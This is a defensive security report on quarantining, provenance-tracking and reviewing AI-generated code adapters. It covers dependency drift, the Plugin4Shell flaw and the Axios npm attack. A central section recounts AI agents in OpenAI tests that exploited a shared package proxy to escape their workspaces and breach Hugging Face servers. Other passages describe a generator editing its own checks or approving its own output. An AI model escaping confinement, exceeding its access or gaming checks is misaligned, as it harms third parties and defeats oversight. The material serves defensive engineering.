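The build should also refer to the base image by its hash, because the publisher can move a name such as "python:3.13" to a different image. Including the permissions in the manifest makes an approval lapse if a colleague later adds a third address. The keys should stay out of the manifest so the company can replace a key without a new approval.

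### Checking the hash when the code loads

A reviewer examines the files in quarantine, but production runs a copy. An administrator may later edit that copy to fix an urgent problem, or an attacker may alter it. A hash check at deployment misses both changes, so the program that starts the adapter should recompute the hashes at every start and refuse to run anything that doesn't match. It should get the expected hashes from the approval record, which the production server must not be able to edit.

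Even then, someone could change a file after the check and before Python reads it. This gap can last for hours, because Python reads some files only when the program first needs them. Using a read-only copy of the files prevents such changes. The check should also refuse any file that isn't on the list. Python stores compiled versions of source files in a separate folder and may run those instead, so an attacker who puts a malicious one there may get it to run without changing the source files or their hashes.

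### A pinned server with changing dependencies

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes what James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. AI coding assistants on the workstation used MCP servers to manage other systems. In one week, the servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 of these systems, including the firewall.

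The configuration named an exact version of each server, but one server still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for handling access tokens and the MCP software development kit.

The assistants started each server with uvx, which fetches and launches a Python package in one step. One community project had published a lock file with hashes, but uvx did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it selected dependency versions from PyPI again, so the pin fixed only the version of the server's own package, and the versions of about 60 other packages could change.

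An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the store contained 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days. Most of the new package versions in these builds were presumably ordinary updates, and some may have fixed flaws. But any rebuild could pick up a malicious release, even one that stays on the registry for only a few hours.

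Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or image build. Fetching at launch is worse because the new code runs immediately, whereas a company can test a new image before using it. The 35 servers aren't a random sample, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is among MCP servers in general. Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with this problem, but Help Net Security doesn't report how many he talked to.

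Drift can also break a server without any attacker. In August 2025, a developer wrote in the chat archive of the Lean community (2025) that automatic updates by uvx had caused a fault in his MCP server. He fixed it by requiring one exact version of the MCP software kit instead of accepting any later version. This prevents the same accident, but the kit's own dependencies can still change unless a lock file pins them too.

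Corelight also tested whether freezing five servers would stop drift. The team pinned each server to a particular state of its source code, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly without uvx and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the first day's. This is good evidence that freezing stops drift, but weaker evidence against tampering, because an attacker can alter a package's files without changing its entry in the list.

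Frozen code also stops receiving fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected server the next morning, with a log of the changes.

The same routine would suit the invoice adapter. A script can compare the approved lock file with a vulnerability database every night, without contacting the production server. If it finds a flaw, the company updates the lock file in a new workspace, which produces a new final hash, and repeats the tests and approval. This takes longer than an automatic update. If approval usually takes a month, freezing versions may leave the adapter exposed to known flaws for too long.

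### Plugin4Shell

Even an exact pin fails if the software doesn't check what it receives. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes this flaw in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tool settings. A plugin catalogue can pin a plugin to one commit, a saved state of its source code identified by a hash. The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it.

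Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to hold. As Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains, Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the new code could reach people who had installed the plugin earlier and done nothing since. AIR told the four vendors in June 2026. By late September, they had responded as follows:

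- Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released in June.
- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0.
- Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot.
- Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring, and advised users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its hosting service blocks the technique. The researchers object that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Their objection is sound, because a check inside the agent would protect users wherever the plugin came from.

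Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared these accounts with the vendors' pages. OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 don't, so a company using those notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry. Digital Matters also found no entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that many scanning tools rely on.

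The fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the flaw was real. AIR's estimate of "millions of agents affected" refers to the products' users and doesn't count attacks. An attacker must first control a plugin's repository, but AIR found in earlier research that outsiders had taken over the repositories of 925 agent skills already in use. AIR has a commercial interest, since it sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected.

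Red Hat gives a different account of Claude Code in an August 2026 guide for plugin developers. It says that plugins have no version pinning or content hash, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its developers last published. Both accounts may be partly right, because a catalogue can pin a plugin but doesn't have to. A company can check whether its own plugins are pinned by looking at their catalogue entries.

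*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remedy as a single line of code that compares what arrived with the pin and stops if they differ. The program that loads the invoice adapter needs the same line. A simple test is to change one character in a copy of the adapter, try to load it under the approved hash, and confirm that it does not start.

### What a provenance record contains

Provenance records how an adapter was produced, which a matching hash doesn't show. Two specifications have made provenance fairly uniform. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) builds on it by defining what a provenance record contains and grading how well the build system resists tampering, from level 1 to level 3.

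The builder, the system that turns source files into the finished artifact, normally signs the record. For the invoice adapter, that would be the company's build server. The record begins with the artifact's hash, which ties it to one exact file. According to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, the rest has two parts. The first lists the build procedure, the settings the person requesting the build could choose, the settings the builder chose, and the dependencies it used. The second identifies the builder and the run.

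SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* lists what the verifier checks:

1. The signature comes from a key that the verifier already trusts.
2. The hash in the record matches the artifact.
3. The record is of the expected type.
4. The verifier trusts this builder, and up to a certain level.

These checks establish that a trusted builder made this record about this file. The company still has to compare the record's contents with its own expectations. The adapter should stay in quarantine if the record names a source repository that nobody at the company recognises, even if the signature is valid.

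An older version of the SLSA specification states that users have no option but to trust the builder to record the provenance faithfully. The generator should therefore have no access to the build server's signing key, or it could sign a false record about its own code.

SLSA levels don't cover code quality or protect against a producer who intends harm, and an artifact's level is independent of its dependencies' levels. In the Codecov attack, one of the specification's examples, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the software. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. In another example, a contractor with access to SushiSwap's source repository added code that redirected cryptocurrency to himself. A build record would have described that code accurately, and the specification suggests a second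 reviewer as the remedy.

A malicious package can have valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that an attacker who controls a project's automated build can publish a release with the usual provenance evidence.

### How widely developers publish and check provenance

According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm introduced support for provenance records in 2023 and PyPI in 2024. The paper points out that these records identify who built a package but not which registry supplied it, so they don't replace the allowlist entry that ties a package to its source.

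*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. Between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had provenance for their latest release, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found provenance on at least one release for 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages in his samples. His samples contain only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and they favour projects that publish often and automatically. The lower figures better represent a registry as a whole, while the higher ones better represent the active packages that an adapter is likely to use.

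There is less evidence about how many users check these records. Since November 2025, pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use it, which is a small number for GitHub, although he couldn't count private projects.

The setting blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and a single release of the semver package caused 14 of those failures. The maintainers had published that release by hand as a security fix for users of an older version, so it lacked the usual evidence. Almost a thousand of the repositories had made an exception for it.

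It also offers limited protection against stolen accounts. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with 41 malicious releases and found that the setting would have flagged 17 of them. The attackers could have evaded it for 15 of the 17 by adding evidence with the access they already had. In a broader count of attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had any earlier evidence to compare with. Refusing every release less than one day old would have blocked 36 of the 41. The attacks are a selection of well-documented cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company should introduce a minimum release age first.

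A stricter check compares the signer's full identity with the one on earlier releases. This raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two suitably signed releases, largely because the signer's certificate also names the source code's branch or version label, which often changes. A company that builds its own adapters can avoid most of these alerts by checking only the repository and the build procedure.

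#### Rebuilding as a check on the builder

An independent rebuild checks the builder's claim about how an artifact was made. A second machine builds the artifact from the recorded source and settings, and a tool compares the two results. Solarin and colleagues tried this with published packages, using only public information. Of the rebuilds that finished, between 53% and 87% matched, depending on the registry. They counted rebuilds as matches despite small differences in files that don't affect what the program does. They also left out packages without a link to public source code, so the share for all packages is lower.

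Most of the remaining mismatches had benign causes, such as unpinned versions of build tools or dependencies. A company's rebuilds of the invoice adapter should match more often, because the adapter's manifest pins all of these versions. A mismatch would then be unusual enough to investigate. Like the test with a second compiler, a rebuild helps only if the two machines don't share a compromised tool.

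### What a record for generated code should add

A rebuild starts from finished source code. Repeating the generation job can't verify how a model wrote that code, because the model may write a different adapter from the same prompt. The company therefore has to record what happens during the original job.

| Entry | For the invoice adapter | What it helps to find later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The provider's exact version name, or a hash of the model file if the company runs the model itself | Every adapter from a model that turns out to be poisoned |
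| Generator software | Its version, settings and instruction files | Planted instructions, such as the AGENTS.md file in NVIDIA's test |
| Prompt | The original request and all later corrections | Whether a person asked for the behaviour |
| Retrieved documents | Both API descriptions and every page the generator opened, with their hashes | Every adapter that relied on a document with a prompt injection |
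| Tools | Each command and MCP server, with versions and results | Where an unexpected address or package came from |
| Changes | Edits by people, and tests that the generator changed or dropped | Who or what introduced a fault |

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites two studies that support the entries for the model and the documents. In one, a poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when the prompt had a certain style, yet lost less than 5% on ordinary functional tests. In the other, one poisoned sample in a collection of reference material led to vulnerabilities in 48% of the generated code. Researchers carried out both attacks, so the figures show what such an attack can do, not how common it is.

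The software that runs the workspace should write this record, because the generator could omit changes from a record it wrote itself. The record may contain customer data from a sample invoice or a key accidentally pasted into the prompt, so the company can keep the full text in restricted storage and put only its hash in the signed record. An investigator can later use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the text.

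In-toto allows new types of statement, so the company can keep the generation record as a separate signed statement about the same adapter, alongside the build record. The workspace signs the record of how the code was written, and the build server signs the record of how the source files became the finished artifact.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a layer that collects existing records and uses them to decide whether an agent's output may move to the next stage. Each record counts as proof only of the fact it covers, so a signed build record doesn't show that a person with the right authority approved the result. The paper also describes an inventory tool, kBs-aibom, that separates what a system's owner has declared from what the tool has inferred or could not resolve. The invoice adapter's record would benefit from the same distinction, because the company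 has to rely on the provider's unverifiable statement about which model it used.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) uses "provenance" in another sense. Its method searches a model's training data for code that resembles a generated snippet, which can identify the original author and licence. The method needs access to the training data, which a company that rents a model rarely has, and it doesn't show which documents the generator read during the job.

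*EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) comes closest to a full history. Its system records the successive states of code during AI-assisted development, which SLSA and in-toto don't model, and anchors the record on a blockchain so that outsiders can verify it. The researchers have deployed it only on a very small scale. They acknowledge that someone could fabricate a state before committing it to the record, and suggest in-toto-style signed attestations to address this. A company that only needs to check its own adapters can do without the blockchain and keep the record in a log that neither the generator nor the adapter's developers can edit.

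## Two incidents: an exploited package proxy and a poisoned package release

Two attacks in 2026 tested package controls. In one, AI agents at OpenAI took over a package proxy and used it to escape their workspaces. In the other, an attacker published malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests, which adapters need to do.

### OpenAI's workspaces and their shared proxy

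In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes workspaces similar to the one for the invoice adapter. Each test or training run had its own container with a command line, Python and a package installer. Many runs had no direct internet access but could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

Many runs logged in to the proxy with the same credential, which also let them store files there. The proxy could reach the internet because it had to fetch packages. The security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the shared credential undid much of the separation between containers, since they all logged in to the proxy as the same user.

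In May, agents that lacked files for their tasks began to leave notes for each other on the proxy. One agent wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The notes grew into a message board, which the agents created without exploiting a security flaw. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy, which gave them internet access and, in July, a route to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

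On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its workspace tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound rules blocked it. The agent then got out through the proxy, which had its own internet connection and was exempt from the rules. In Lampson's terms, OpenAI had trusted the proxy instead of confining it.

### Warnings between May and July

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
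| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the proxy as a message board and a way into other systems | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
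| 5 July | The proxy had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flawed routes, then resumed the tests on 7 July |

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after another alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

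The decision of 27 June is the most instructive because the responders had correctly worked out what was happening. The activity may have looked normal for a hacking test. An organisation that generates adapters can decide in advance to stop any job that uses the proxy for anything other than downloading a package. A false alarm then interrupts only one job, which someone can restart after reading the log.

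JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls the speed of repairs the leading factor in security and notes that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs are useful, but this timeline is a poor argument for relying on them, because agents had been getting out through the proxy since May and found a different flaw within two days of the rebuild.

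Destroying each workspace on time would not have prevented the spread either, because the proxy's storage lasted longer than the workspaces. On 19 July, agents using another model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the proxy that allowed anonymous reads. They used it to regain administrator access.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required a microVM for every run in this environment and at first denied all outgoing traffic. It also blocked access to the proxy and later removed it from the environment. The report then sets out three lasting changes to how high-risk or untrusted code runs:

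- The code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that the code can still reach.

The agents got out through a permitted service, so the first change is the least relevant to how they escaped. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that an OpenAI engineer argued for microVMs over containers in a public talk on 1 July, a week before the escape through the rebuilt proxy. The proxy also needs strong isolation, because on 19 July agents broke out of its container and took control of the machine running it.

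Two network layers fail together if they share the same exception, as when both allow traffic to the proxy and neither limits where the proxy can connect. The outer layer is most useful when it restricts the proxy's own connections, so the third change is the one that closes the route the agents used. OpenAI explains these changes in its report but includes no results from attacks on the new design.

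### How to secure a package proxy

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general lesson from the incident that if a workload can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can also reach everything that destination can reach. GitLab gives four pieces of advice.

The first is to block the routes that a build client doesn't need for downloading packages, such as those for the proxy's administrative functions and for renewing access tokens. After the rebuild in July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had abused and restricted their requests, but agents could still create folders, and they wrote messages in the folder names. It is safer to permit only downloads, which for the invoice job means only downloads of the approved packages.

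GitLab also recommends limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. The invoice adapter is written in Python, so its proxy needs only PyPI. PyPI accepts uploads at a separate address, which the organisation can leave blocked. Blocking uploads matters because code published from a workspace can harm others. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

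The third recommendation is to monitor the proxy, which is fairly easy because its normal traffic varies little. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outward transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function. In GitLab's account, the escape took about an hour, which would leave defenders little time. But OpenAI's report, published two weeks after GitLab's account, dates the first file that agents wrote to the proxy to 20 April, so an alert on that file would have come more than eleven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

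GitLab advises treating any service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet. In practice, this means installing updates promptly and disabling anonymous access. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog warned in its release notes that several of the flaws it fixed could be combined into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. Anonymous access is off by default.

Attacks on package proxies also happen outside AI tests. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) relays reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw and two others to its list of vulnerabilities with known attacks.

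### Whether the workspaces needed a proxy

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". In his view, an agent that needs a package should ask a person or another agent to put it in a read-only location. OpenAI had the proxy because some runs needed to install packages, and because an internal source reduced outside contact and made installation more reliable.

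Keirstead's objection is convincing for the invoice adapter. The organisation knows the adapter's two packages and their dependencies before the job starts, so it can copy the files into the workspace's image and doesn't need a proxy. Someone still has to download the files from PyPI, but on a machine that generated code can't contact. New packages need a person's approval anyway. This would be slower for a research group that runs thousands of different tasks with unpredictable needs, so a tightly restricted proxy may be a reasonable compromise there.

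### Limits of the OpenAI case

The incident can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary code generation. OpenAI was measuring its models' maximum hacking ability, so it ran them without the safeguards in its products. An internal research model trained to be persistent did most of the damage. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

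In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions of its Codex product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure to below 1% of its earlier level. The report includes no outside confirmation of that figure, but a large reduction is plausible.

However, the first attempts in May were not hacking tests. In one training run, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on links it couldn't open, and it tried to reach them by attacking the proxy. A generator that lacks an API description it needs is in much the same position. This is another reason to let it report failure. The organisation should also check that every document the generator needs is in the workspace before the job starts.

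### The Axios releases of 31 March 2026

The attack on Axios began about two weeks earlier, when someone posing as a company founder approached its lead maintainer. The maintainer describes what happened in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. The attackers invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The program he installed gave them remote access to the computer and to his npm account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

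The attackers prepared a second package, plain-crypto-js, whose name resembles that of a real encryption package. They first published a harmless copy, which StepSecurity (2026) interprets as a way to avoid alarms about brand-new packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) dates the malicious version to 23:59 UTC on 30 March. Axios 1.14.1 followed at 00:21 on 31 March, and a poisoned release of the older 0.x series at about 01:00.

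The source code of Axios 1.14.1 was identical to the previous version's. The only meaningful change to its package file was one new line that named plain-crypto-js as a dependency. Nothing in Axios used plain-crypto-js, but npm installed it automatically and ran its installation script. The script downloaded a program that let the attackers control the computer, then deleted itself and replaced plain-crypto-js's package file with a clean one.

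The attackers used the maintainer's account to delete reports of the problem on GitHub. Another maintainer contacted npm directly. According to the post-mortem, version 1.14.1 was removed at 03:15, after being available for just under three hours. Datadog puts the removal at about 03:40.

### Which controls would have stopped the Axios attack

Suppose a company's generator was writing a JavaScript version of the invoice adapter that night, with Axios as one of its two permitted packages.

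| Control | Effect on the attack |
| --- | --- |
| Lock file from before the attack | Stops it, if the installer follows the file exactly |
| Lock file created during those three hours | Fails, because it records the malicious version and its matching hash |
| Minimum release age of a day or more | Stops it |
| Allowlist of direct packages only | Fails, because Axios is on the list |
| Allowlist that includes transitive dependencies | Stops it, because plain-crypto-js isn't on the list |
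| Installation scripts switched off | Stops it, because the malicious code ran only from such a script |
| Egress limited to approved addresses | Blocks the download of the remote-control program |
| Static analysis of the adapter | Fails, because the adapter's own code is harmless |
| Refusal of releases with weaker provenance | Stops 1.14.1, but probably not the 0.x release |

The problem in the second row particularly affects generated adapters. A new adapter has no old lock file, and npm had marked 1.14.1 as the latest version, so an ordinary install command would have fetched it. A caching proxy could have prolonged the exposure by serving its stored copy after npm removed the original.

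Blocking the download also creates evidence. StepSecurity's monitoring tool detected the compromise in the network traffic of a real project's build. Inspecting the workspace afterwards would have been much less useful because the package file looked clean. The United Nations University warns that neither running npm's audit command nor manually inspecting the installed folder would reveal the compromise.

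An isolated container without egress rules would have given only partial and unreliable protection. Datadog found that the Linux version of the remote-control program crashed in containers because of a bug, but only after it had sent the attackers a list of files.

Version 1.14.0 had a provenance record showing that it came from the project's automated build, but 1.14.1 had none, so a rule against releases with weaker provenance than earlier ones would have refused it. The 0.x series still used an ordinary access token, so its earlier releases probably had no such record to compare with. The attackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and might have been able to publish through the automated build, which would have given the release the usual record.

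According to the timeline in Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, an automated scanner from the company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js about six minutes after it was published, before the first malicious Axios release. A proxy that checked the scanner's results could have blocked the package, though one quick detection doesn't show how often the scanner misses malicious packages.

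### OpenAI's experience as an Axios user

The Axios attack also affected OpenAI. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated job for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran Axios version 1.14.1. The job had access to the certificate that identifies software as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway, so users had to update their applications.

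OpenAI blamed two settings. The job referred to one component by a movable label instead of a fixed hash, and it had no minimum age for new packages. The company then sped up the introduction of a minimum age and of software that checks package provenance.

Six weeks after the Axios attack, another malicious package reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was introducing the new settings in stages, and these computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download. The malware stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, and OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates again. A company can avoid this gap by enforcing the minimum age on the package proxy, as long as its computers and workspaces can't reach the public registries any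 other way.

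## Field evidence on quarantine, human review and promotion

An organisation can keep every adapter in quarantine until someone records a decision, but making sure that person has looked at the adapter is harder. Studies of working programmers suggest that many approve generated code and agents' actions with little reading, especially when there is a lot to approve.

### The states between generation and production

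The invoice adapter can be in one of seven states. A program outside the workspace moves it from one to the next and records the time and the reason.

| State | Condition for entering it | What the adapter can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | The named files have left the workspace, and a separate program has computed their final hash | Nothing |
| Checked | Static analysis and the hidden tests found nothing that blocks promotion, and the record of activity matches the written permissions | Test services, during the tests only |
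| Awaiting review | The promotion record is complete | Nothing |
| Approved | A named person has approved this hash | Nothing, until the production keys exist |
| Limited release | The approved files are in the production store, and both services have issued narrow keys | Both live services, for up to 50 invoices a day |
| Full release | Two weeks have passed without a blocked connection or a wrong ledger entry | Both live services, for all invoices |
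| Revoked | The approval has expired, or someone on duty suspects a fault | Nothing, because the keys no longer work |

If an adapter fails a check in quarantine, the generator replaces it with a new version, which has a new hash and starts again at the first state. Repairing the adapter in place could leave a reviewer reading one version's code beside another version's test results.

Limited release exposes the adapter to real invoices, which contain oddities that the tests don't cover. Two weeks will probably not reveal a very rare fault, so the main benefit is that a posting mistake affects at most 700 invoices. Limited release does not reduce the harm a thief could do with a stolen key unless the ledger itself enforces the daily limit.

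Revocation has to work at any hour, without the person who approved the adapter. Someone on duty cancels both keys, and the program that loads the adapter then rejects its hash. Cazalet advises teams to design a control's rollback before its rollout, and the same order makes sense for adapters. A company should practise revoking a harmless adapter, because otherwise it may discover during an attack that a second server still runs a copy of the one it revoked.

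### Separation of generator and approver

In the sequence of quarantine, human review and promotion, the generator needs permission only to put files into quarantine. If it could approve adapters, a prompt injection in an API description could make it write a harmful adapter and then approve it. Even without an attacker, a generator can miss flaws in its own code, as the models in *Broken by Default* sometimes did.

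If the generator could change the checks, it could add its own folder to the list of files the analyser skips. The promotion record would correctly show no findings, and the reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. A generator with write access to the production store could replace an approved adapter and bypass the earlier states, unless the hash check at loading caught the replacement.

Separate accounts can enforce most of this. Only the promotion program can write to the production store, and it acts only on an approval signed with a person's key. But a generator that runs on the reviewer's own computer may be able to use the reviewer's open browser session to approve the adapter. A hardware key that the reviewer has to touch prevents this.

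*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is often useful, but it means a refusal has to hold on every route into production. The person who requested the adapter also shouldn't be its only approver, because that person wrote the permissions and may not notice that they are too broad.

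### The promotion record for the invoice adapter

The promotion record puts what the adapter may do next to what it did. Here is one for the invoice adapter, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hash | c27a5e, the final hash computed from the manifest |
| Written permissions | Read invoices at one billing address. Post new entries at one ledger address, with four fields: invoice number, date, amount and customer number |
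| Observed network activity | 340 requests to the test billing service and 338 to the test ledger. No other connections or name lookups, including blocked ones |
| New packages | None. Both packages and their dependencies were already on the allowlist |
| Scanner results | No blocking findings. One notice: the code computes an address at run time |
| Reviewer | A named person in the finance systems team, who did not request the adapter and who read all 400 lines |
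| Expiry | Six months after approval |

The reviewer has to investigate two entries. One is that the adapter made two more requests to the billing service than to the ledger, perhaps because two test invoices arrived twice and it correctly posted each of them once. The other is the run-time address, whose source the reviewer has to find. The reviewer records both answers so that the next reviewer doesn't have to repeat the work.

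Software outside the generator's control fills in everything except the reviewer's entries. The scanner entry should also include the rule version, because a clean result from last year's rules is weaker evidence than one from today's.

A named owner matters because someone has to answer for the adapter later. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about reviewing pull requests. Of these, 29.3% said unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for code written by people.

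An expiry date makes someone review a forgotten adapter. But if the loading program enforces the date strictly, invoices stop reaching the ledger that day. The owner therefore needs a warning several weeks ahead to have time to get a new approval.

### Changes that require a new approval

Any change to the final hash ends the approval. Some changes leave the hash as it was but still undermine the decision:

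- The billing service or the ledger gives the adapter's key more rights.
- Someone loosens the production network rules.
- The company uses the adapter for other data, such as payroll records.
- The billing service starts to return information that the reviewer didn't know about.
- New people or agents may call the adapter, if it is an MCP server.

The hash check can't detect changes to keys, network rules or data, so the owners of these need a way to tell the adapter's owner about them. A restart or a busier month needs no new approval. For a security update that changes only the lock file, the reviewer can check only the changed packages and the new test results.

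### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The study's main estimate of the increase from AI use alone is smaller, about 1.5 times.

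The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% over the same period. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

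An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading, and the data can't distinguish these approvals from careless ones. But careful review didn't get faster. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume grew. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace with the volume by letting work bypass human review.

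The merge rate stayed roughly flat, with a small decline from 91% to 85% by one count. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Flat revert rates don't show that review found security faults. People revert a change when they notice that it broke something, and an adapter that copies bank details into the wrong field may break nothing. If 20 of 1,000 proposed changes visibly fail after release and another 10 would leak data quietly, the revert rate is about 2% whether reviewers stop all ten leaks or miss them all, until someone discovers a leak.

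The researchers estimate that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and pull requests by 1.8, so the share of pull requests reverted fell even though the number of reverts rose. The revert rate also misses faults that teams repair with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues found that developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. Developers also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they may simply have been busier.

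A company has to test its reviewers to know whether they find security faults. It can add a few adapters with known, harmless faults, such as an extra field in the ledger entry, to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The promotion program must refuse these adapters even if a reviewer approves them.

### What reviewers say and what they do

Programmers say they are stricter with generated code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, 55.2% accepted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, about twice the share for human-written code, and respondents relied less on test coverage.

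These answers describe intentions, and they don't contradict the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted. Reviewers may well block a change they doubt, but a reviewer with twice the usual load may not read enough of the change to develop doubts about it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% received no review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. People helped review about 16% of all the pull requests.

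Review rates depend heavily on the project, which makes that figure less damning. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human work. The remaining comments include remarks like "thanks", so the review rates overstate how often somebody examined the code.

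Findings differ on whether generated code takes more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

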